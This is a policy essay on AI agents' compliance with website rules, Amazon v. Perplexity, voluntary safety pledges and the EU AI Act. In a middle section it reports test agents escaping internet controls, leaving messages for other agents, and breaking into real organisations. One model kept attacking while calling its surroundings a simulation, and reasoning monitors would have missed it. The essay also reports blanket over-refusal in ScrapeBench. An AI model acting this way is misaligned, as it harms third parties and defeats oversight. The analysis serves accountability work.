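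The best-known non-compliance rates come from TollBit, which sells websites a way to charge AI bots for access. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% earlier. Digiday reported that the figure was 30% in the last quarter of that year. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reported that about 15% of the page-fetching bots TollBit identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached pages that those sites had disallowed.

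The latest figure doesn't show that compliance improved in 2026, because it covers only Europe and only bots that fetch a page for a user, and it appears to count bots where the earlier figures counted requests. TollBit also has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. But it can count only the bots it recognises, so its figures leave out any that pass for human visitors. I trust the rise during 2025 more than any single percentage.

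Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. In the European data, ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that had named them. Only 9% of European sites disallowed Anthropic's equivalent bot, Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. A bot that few sites have named has few opportunities to break a rule, so a low count of violations may only mean that site owners haven't heard of it.

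### Does the rule apply when a person asked?

Many of these "bypasses" are deliberate and documented. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed a statement from its documentation that ChatGPT-User complied with robots.txt. It now says that the rules may not apply because a user starts each visit. Perplexity takes the same view of its own page fetcher. Google added a bot called Google-Agent to its documentation in March 2026, with a note that bots of this type generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says that all three of its bots follow robots.txt.

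OpenAI's position has some merit. The standard was written with search engines in mind, whose crawlers follow links on their own schedule. A person who opens a fare page in a browser has never had to consult robots.txt, and it isn't obvious why that should change when she has an assistant open it for her. But the argument is much weaker when a site blocks ChatGPT-User by name, because the owner has considered that particular bot and doesn't want it there. Anthropic's policy also suggests that an assistant can be useful without ignoring such requests.

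Ignoring robots.txt and hiding a bot's identity are separate issues. Perplexity publishes names for its bots, but Staufer and colleagues note in the agent index that Cloudflare has documented undeclared crawlers, which it attributes to Perplexity, using generic signatures to get around blocks. Perplexity defends ignoring robots.txt by saying that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". That may justify fetching the page, but it doesn't explain why the bot should go unnamed.

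In a survey by the Engelberg Center, a research centre at New York University, organisations with online collections reported that some bots identify themselves clearly while others try to hide where they come from. Many respondents noticed the growth in traffic only when it knocked their collections offline.

Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* suggests that newcomers have a reason to hide their crawlers' identity because sites can block them without losing search traffic. By contrast, some established search companies use one bot for both search and AI training, so a small site that blocks the bot also disappears from search results. Most sites therefore let it in. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. But the explanation also fits the model of compliance in the previous section, since a company loses more by identifying itself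 when sites have less to lose by blocking it.

### Agents that never read the rules

Agents and crawlers sometimes break a site's rules without anyone having decided that they should. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested whether agents comply with a site's ban on scraping (collecting its content automatically). They gathered the robots.txt files and terms of service of 1,895 popular websites and found that 1,626 prohibited scraping. GPT-5.2 classified the sites and agreed with human checkers on about 98% of a sample.

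The researchers then told six agents to scrape each site's landing page. Each agent could use a page-loading tool up to five times, enough to read the rules first. An agent complied if it loaded no page other than the rules. The researchers varied the instruction, from a bare request to one that included the full text of the site's rules and a warning about the law. The table gives the share of the 1,626 prohibited sites on which each agent complied.

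| Model behind the agent | Bare request | Rules included, with legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near zero | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near zero | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near zero | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near zero | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Much of the noncompliance happens because agents don't know a site's rules. Reminding them that most websites have policies on scraping made almost no difference, but giving them the text of the rules, without any warning, raised compliance above 70% for GPT, Claude and Gemini. Qwen complied on only 2.9% of sites even when given the rules, so ignorance doesn't explain its behavior.

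Even when given links to the rules, Claude opened robots.txt on every site and still scraped more than half of them. One possible reason is that 1,024 of the 1,626 sites ban scraping only in their terms of service, so an agent that checks robots.txt will find no ban there.

When told to "ignore the terms", Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that banned scraping (last column) but also 98.5% of the sites that had no ban, so the 99.7% may not reflect resistance to a bad instruction. Imperial and colleagues think the wording may have set off a blanket refusal. They also gave the task to 180 people, who complied with bans about as often as the agents did and refused far more often than the agents when scraping was allowed.

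The test has limits. Loading one landing page does little harm, and the instruction explicitly ordered the agent to scrape, so a compliant agent had to disobey its user. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Still, the experiment shows that developers could fix the problem. A traveller will never paste an airline's terms of service into her request, but a developer could have the agent load them automatically.

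### What developers disclose about 30 agents

The *2025 AI Agent Index* gives a wider view of how agents present themselves to websites. Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and kept the 30 that met their criteria at the end of 2025. Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

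Developers of seven agents publish a stable user-agent string and a range of network addresses. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. Six agents look like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. The resemblance isn't always deliberate, because an agent that works inside a browser on the user's own computer uses that computer's address. But at least one developer, Browser Use, promotes its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

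For 16 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs, or how the agent accesses pages. Cost and inattention probably explain some of these omissions. Makers of business agents often leave disclosure to their customers, many of whom may not know that they are responsible for it.

Identification is also less useful when a website can learn nothing else about the agent. The index has eight safety items for each agent, and 135 of the 240 were blank. Developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing a product's abilities, risks and test results. Only Claude Code had information on all eight items, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it on one.

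An airline that received a validly signed request from most of these agents would therefore know whose agent it was but very little about whether to trust it. Small companies may lack the money for safety testing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because nine agents came with published scores on capability tests, and often the same developers published nothing comparable on safety. Companies have a commercial reason to publish capability scores.

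Comet did badly on this part of the index. It had the highest level of autonomy of any agent in the index, and users had no easy way to intervene in a task before it finished. The index's researchers found no published safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet. Security researchers had found in 2025 that it was vulnerable to prompt injection.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Comet runs on the user's own computer. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the appeals court as saying that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". Amazon's servers receive requests only from the customer's browser, which is logged in to her account.

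Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Amazon's complaint was partly about security. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*, it alleged that Comet covertly entered password-protected accounts and exposed customers to attack. It also objected that Perplexity did not disclose when the agent was shopping and sent sensitive data to its own servers. A screenshot of someone's account can include a home address and past purchases. Researchers had found flaws in Comet, so it was reasonable for a shop to want to know when an agent was using a customer's account, at least to warn the customer or investigate a disputed order.

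Perplexity had a serious argument too, because the signal Amazon wanted would also have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon's interest in how people shop goes beyond their safety. It has its own AI shopping assistant, and it has also blocked Meta's agent. If agents must identify themselves and platforms may refuse any agent they like, a platform can decide which rivals its customers may use. Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of an anti-hacking law that Congress had aimed at something more like "breaking and entering", as Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reported before the appeal hearing.

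Both companies can be right, because Amazon could block agents both to protect its customers and to keep out competitors. Nobody outside Amazon could say which motive mattered more.

The law in question was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking statute, along with a similar Californian one. The CFAA makes it illegal to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. In it, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly given that party their passwords. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied that reasoning to AI agents before this dispute.

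In March 2026 a federal district court in California found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts through Comet without Amazon's authorisation. It issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still going on, to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the court considered that the customers' permission did not make up for the lack of Amazon's.

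The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Its decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers, a question that comes before whether the access was authorised. The court took "access" to mean entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by itself count as entry. Nor could the Assistant have accessed Amazon's computers, because the statute applies to people and legal entities, and the court considered the Assistant a tool. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

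Another reason the court read the statute narrowly is that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity was hacking Amazon, customers who had asked it to shop for them might be accomplices to a federal crime. Judge Milan Smith also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

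Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity's reading of the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the decision legally and technically correct because users operate the tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation.

### What the ruling leaves open

The decision concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court held only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims with the evidence so far. The case has gone back to the district court. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to be entering Amazon's servers itself, or whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law for what the Assistant does.

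The ruling also did not stop Amazon from setting its own terms of service. National Law Review considers this the most practical part of the ruling for website owners, and expects contracts and technical controls to work better against agents than anti-hacking law. But the customer is the one who agreed to Amazon's terms, and a shop that enforces its ban on agents by suing customers or closing their accounts will lose sales.

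The ruling also depends heavily on where the software runs. National Law Review notes that a case could look very different if a provider's own servers connected directly to the website. According to the index, ChatGPT Agent works this way, using a browser on a computer that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI, the only company that signed its agent's requests, may therefore have less legal protection than a company whose agent runs on the customer's laptop and doesn't identify itself. The court was interpreting a 1980s hacking statute and had no reason to consider this effect, but developers now have a legal reason to choose the design that websites find harder to recognise.

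### Which failures a law could cure

Disagreement over a rule's scope is the easiest of these failures to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic treat the same line in the same file differently because the standard doesn't settle whether that line covers a bot acting for a user. A legislature or regulator could decide that, and companies as visible as these would probably comply.

A law could also deal with companies that hide their agents for fear of being blocked, but only requiring agents to identify themselves would be a poor way to do it. Perplexity would have to announce the Assistant, Amazon would block it, and Amazon would get the result that the Ninth Circuit refused. A fairer law would also limit the grounds on which a large platform may refuse an identified agent. Those limits would be difficult to enforce because a platform can nearly always find a security reason. Still, letting an agency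 demand evidence for that reason would be an improvement, since platforms don't currently have to give a reason at all.

Where ignorance or cost is the problem, the law would have to put the duty on developers, since users won't read the rules and small deployers may not know they exist. The *ScrapeBench* results suggest that agents built on most of the models would comply much more often if they always received a site's rules. But a developer that fears a fine for every violation could easily make its agent refuse nearly everything, as Claude did in *ScrapeBench* when the instruction mentioned ignoring the terms.

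The law could cover some agents that run on the user's own machine. The Ninth Circuit was bound by the word "accesses", but a new statute could apply to whoever supplies the software, even if it runs on a customer's laptop, as Comet does. That would work for Perplexity but not for a hobbyist who downloads an open-source agent and changes it, and developers of seven of the 30 agents in the index publish the code of their agent framework. No regulator is going to pursue individual users over unsigned requests, so the free identifier software that Chan and colleagues imagine would probably achieve more.

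That leaves people who intend harm. Fraud with stolen cards is already a crime, and someone who commits it won't be deterred by another rule about identifiers. The rule would help indirectly at best, because if nearly every legitimate agent identified itself, a site could treat the remaining automated traffic with more suspicion. But the site would first have to tell that traffic apart from human visitors, who carry no identifier either, and the surest way to do that is to make people prove who they are before they can buy a ticket.

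## What companies have promised governments, and how the promises are checked

Some of the most serious break-ins by AI agents in 2026 happened while developers were testing how well their own models could hack. In July, OpenAI ran such tests with weaker safeguards than those on its public products. Its agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

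OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages where other agents could read them. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about this message board, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

### Who disclosed what, and when

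Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported three more cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The models attacked three real organisations. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks.

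Meta announced a similar break-in on 5 August, also in a test environment that Irregular had misconfigured. The news site The Information had reported it earlier that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Sabin's (2026) *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

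Google contacted the affected companies, and its model had stopped once it recognised that they were real. Google argued that it did not need to tell the public because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is a reasonable view of Google's own model, but other developers and potential victims also learn from such incidents. Meta and Google both spoke publicly only after journalists had the story.

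Anthropic's first account also turned out to be too favorable to its models. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and blamed the test setup more than the model.

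By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, concluding that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Its researchers had rerun the model from points in the original record, adding stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

The September account added a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed the records of it. Its staff came across them while collecting material for an investigation the company had requested from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. So the outside investigation improved the company's account before METR published anything.

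### The Accord of 29 September

The break-ins shaped the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

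The Accord sets out four layers of checks on frontier models, the most capable ones. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The monitoring should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this clause to the companies' disclosures.

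The signed text had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, took part in xAI's place. The dates below come from a Reuters report in The Standard.

| Layer | Agreed on 3 December | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum is |
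| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can halt a test or a release |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines, and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What it must do about a serious problem |

None of the four layers requires an agent identifier or a log that outsiders can consult, so a company could implement all four and still leave the next victim of a break-in unable to tell whose agent was responsible.

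### Effective, verifiable, monitorable, enforceable

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments for national security risks, and it can allow a deal on conditions. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated such conditions applies the same test to the Accord and finds that it leaves others to meet it.

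Much of the official's argument is about wording. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has violated a statement of belief about what it should do. They used "will" only when describing regular meetings to develop standards.

The text is slightly firmer than this suggests, because it also includes the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. But the measures that sentence refers to are vague, so the commitment is vague too. Even the promise to meet carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that competitors who set standards together may face antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued over the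 companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

It is doubtful whether the four layers would work. The signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight, as AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out, and the break-ins happened anyway. An internal team with real authority might have acted on the signs that OpenAI saw in May. But monitoring can run as designed and still miss the problem. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. An auditor who checked only whether the monitors were working as intended might have passed them.

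Outside firms can be a source of risk too. Irregular built the environments in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. These requirements are more specific than anything in the Accord.

The December deadlines make the Accord easier to verify, because a company either has or has not hired an auditor by December 31. Verifying that the controls work is much harder. National Law Review notes that the Accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, who may be working for the company that pays them, and does not require anyone to publish their reports. The public may therefore have to take a company's word that it passed.

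No federal agency has the job of monitoring compliance with the Accord. The administration's AI task force can call the companies to meetings, as it did on 3 December, but the Accord gives it no right to demand documents and contains no penalties. By contrast, the foreign investment committee disclosed in 2024 that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking one of the committee's security agreements.

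### When a broken promise becomes illegal

The main legal route is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives customers if it makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice. The FTC would have a good case against a developer that falsely announced it had hired an outside auditor, if customers chose its agent partly for that reason. Its case would be weak if the company had only expressed a belief about what every company should do.

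Relying on deception law may discourage companies from making promises. A company that says nothing about its safety practices has made no claim for the FTC to test, so its lawyers have reason to keep announcements vague. This probably explains some of the Accord's wording.

Penalties for a first offence are weak. The FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, without a fine. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ruled that the agency could not use its usual route through the federal courts to recover customers' money. The FTC can normally seek large fines, of more than $50,000 per violation, only if the company later violates the order.

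The FTC, for example, accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 they settled with a binding order but no fine. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion, roughly a month's revenue, for violating the order. The order had also required regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. The accountancy firm PwC carried out the one covering February 2015 to February 2017 and found the controls effective. During that period Facebook learned that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. As at DigiNotar, regular outside checks had not prevented the failure.

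Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta, a consumer protection lawyer, writes that the administration used its 2025 AI plan to tell the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC then set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, had opposed the order from the start because it penalised a developer for what other people might do with its tool.

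The break-ins have made the agency more active. It is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that it will compel testimony from executives and obtain documents. Zweifel-Keegan, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, summed up the agency's position in the title of an October column, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson can hold this view without contradicting his earlier one, because a developer's own agents breaking into a company differs from a customer misusing a writing tool.

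### Earlier pledges

The Accord follows a similar round of promises three years earlier. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more joined that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to let independent experts help test their models and to protect model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out in July 2023 that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Critics now say the same about the Accord.

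*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on specific criteria drawn from the eight commitments, giving points only for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

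These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its weights closely but says little about how, partly because details could help a thief, would still score zero. The scores also don't measure how much difference the commitments made, since some companies might have tested their models and published the results without them. But if diligent researchers could not tell whether most companies had kept a promise, the government and customers it was supposed to reassure could not tell either.

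To test whether a pledge changes behaviour, researchers need companies that did not sign it and a measure that the companies do not control. Both exist in the chemical industry. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme. From 1989, members had to commit to its codes on safety and pollution, but the association had no explicit penalties for members that ignored them.

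In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed thousands of American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved more slowly than non-members, and the study found no evidence that joining had sped up their improvement. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of sanctions, which lets a company with a poor record benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

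A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that plants owned by members increased their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The association has since required members to get outside certification.

Journalists and regulators watch six famous AI companies far more closely than they watched the average chemical plant, so a laggard would find it harder to hide. However, the public had better data on the chemical companies, because a law required them to report their emissions every year, whether or not they had joined the programme. Without those figures, nobody could have shown that the programme wasn't working. The Accord requires no comparable figures, such as a count of the times that models reached outside systems.

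### Evaluators inside the companies

The most promising checks come from companies' contracts with outside researchers. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it said the research groups METR and Redwood Research would examine the models' behaviour and publish their findings, along with the terms and scope of their work. Their report came out on the same day in August as OpenAI's own. METR's agreement with Anthropic ran for an initial eight weeks. It gave METR records from outside the period of the break-ins and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

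Both companies have since made longer-lasting arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

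Some redaction is reasonable, since a report might identify a victim or describe an unfixed security flaw. But readers of the published version cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. Evaluators could limit this problem by saying publicly when they disagree with a redaction, and a delay would be easier to accept if it had a fixed maximum.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a public supervisor and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR can still embarrass the company by leaving and explaining why. That possibility puts real pressure on a developer that advertises its commitment to safety, but it would matter less to one that doesn't.

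The FTC also plans to seek testimony from METR, according to AI Central. Its testimony could give important facts to an agency with legal powers. It might also make companies more careful about what they show their evaluators, who could become witnesses against them.

### The case for moving quickly

The Accord has moved faster than legislation, as its supporters point out. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and they are due to hire auditors by the end of the year. Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same measures, when Crowell & Moring's analysis appeared in late October. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits, but they don't begin until 2028. Developers will release many new models before then, so even an imperfect audit in early 2027 could find problems that a better audit in 2028 would find too late.

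*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, favors the flexibility of letting companies choose expert auditors without waiting for the government to license them. Cato also expects audit records to help courts distinguish a company that was reckless from one that honestly missed a risk. The records don't have to be published for this to work, because a court can usually order a company to hand them over.

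The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defending the Accord as "a start". The Accord asks for little that is new, which makes a quick start easier. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development and for outside evaluators inside the companies, but the Accord includes neither.

AI Central suspects that the companies gain most from the sentence in which they accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the six companies would already comply with rules they had written themselves, while smaller developers would have to pay for new teams and auditors. This is speculative as an account of the companies' motives, because several of them had been asking for stricter binding rules. Smaller developers would bear that cost whatever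 the motives were, unless Congress limited the duties to the largest companies.

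## What binding law requires of agents, and how it relies on standards

Under the Accord, nobody outside a company has the right to see its records. A law can create that right, and it also binds companies that would never sign a pledge. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to explain its AI systems and to keep whatever data the office needs. During an inspection, officials can enter the company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.

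A company that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or almost €7 million a day if it takes in €50 billion a year. The AI Office can also make a company's commitments binding. For example, a company under investigation might offer to keep fuller logs. Once the office accepts that offer in a formal decision, breaking it can bring a fine. The FTC gained similar power over Facebook with its 2012 order.

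These powers have limits that informal threats lack. Where national law requires it, a judge must approve an inspection first. The office must publish its decisions on breaches, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. These limits make it harder for officials to pressure a company privately. The risk of such pressure was a weakness of the "agency threats" in Mueller and Yoo's plan.

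The AI Office's new powers mainly cover AI inside the largest online platforms, and systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT Agent. National authorities supervise most other agents, including a start-up's booking agent that runs on another company's model.

### Which agents the Act covers

The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers agents because it rests on features that every agent has, such as working with some autonomy and influencing its surroundings. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) think the Act deliberately omits a separate definition of agents so that legislators need not rewrite the law whenever designs change. The Act did not mention agents until July, when the European Union added "Agentic AI" to a list of codes. These codes record which technologies each certifying body is competent to assess, so the new entry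 creates no duties specific to agents.

The duties that apply to an agent depend mainly on its purpose. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as employment, education and justice. A recruitment agent that ranks CVs is high-risk, and so is a finance agent that judges whether someone should get credit. A customer service agent usually isn't, and neither is the agent that buys a ticket to Lisbon.

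Many agents have no single purpose, which makes this kind of law hard to apply to them. The same agent could book a flight and sort job applications. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its material, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other material showed that such uses were feasible. If the guidelines are adopted in this form, developers of general-purpose agents will have to actually rule out uses such as CV-sorting or accept the full set of high-risk duties.

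A customer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one by giving it a new purpose. The customer then takes over the developer's duties, and the developer must help by supplying documents, information about known faults and technical access. The developer doesn't have to help if it clearly stated that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one, and most developers will presumably include that statement.

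### Logs, stop buttons and disclosure

Suppose a recruitment firm subscribes to a CV-ranking agent. The Act places duties on both the company that puts the agent on the market, called the "provider", and the firm, which is the "deployer" even if the provider runs the software.

The agent must record events automatically, and the firm must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That is long enough for an authority that looks into a complaint quickly, but much too short for the problem Chan and colleagues raised, of a hiring agent whose bias becomes clear only over years of decisions. A firm that deletes its logs after seven months could destroy the evidence of such bias while complying fully with the law.

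The developer must design the agent so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its decisions and halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. The firm using the agent must assign competent people to supervise it, monitor the agent and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that these duties don't fit together, because the developer must specify oversight measures but nothing clearly obliges the firm to carry out the complex ones. This may be a little too pessimistic, since the firm has to follow the developer's instructions for use, and a careful developer can write the measures into them. But a developer that wants to sell subscriptions has a reason to keep its instructions undemanding.

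The stop button is a harder problem. If the agent has already emailed 300 rejections, stopping it protects the next applicant but doesn't help the first 300, some of whom will have accepted other jobs. A "safe state" makes more sense for a machine on a factory floor than for an agent whose actions are messages to other people.

The broadest duty is disclosure, which also applies to agents outside the high-risk category. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The rule covers an agent when it phones an airline's help desk but not when it fills in the airline's booking form, because only software receives the form. So the rule doesn't help an airline identify which of its web visitors are agents.

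### From legal duty to technical standard

The Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee the recruitment agent, but a developer needs to know what that means in practice. The European Union answers such questions through harmonised standards. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write a standard for a particular duty. Their committee drafts it, consults the public and votes. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a developer who follows the standard has met the duty.

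Following the standard is voluntary, but a developer that uses another method has to show that the method satisfies the Act. A developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply, and an authority that doubts this has to rebut the presumption. Few companies will give up that advantage, so in practice the standard becomes the law for everyone except developers with unusual products and good legal support.

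The presumption matters more because developers mostly check their own compliance. Among the eight listed areas, only some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, currently involve an outside certifying body. The developer of the recruitment agent would check its own product against the standard and declare that it complies.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and Nannini and colleagues describe the main drafts as they stood in January 2026. The four below matter most for agents.

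| Subject | Draft | State in January 2026 | What it has to settle for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Working draft | How a person can oversee a long chain of actions |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Working draft | Where to enforce limits on the tools an agent may use |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Working draft | How to take account of autonomy and changing behaviour |
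| Quality management | prEN 18286 | Public consultation complete | How a developer runs and documents its own checks |

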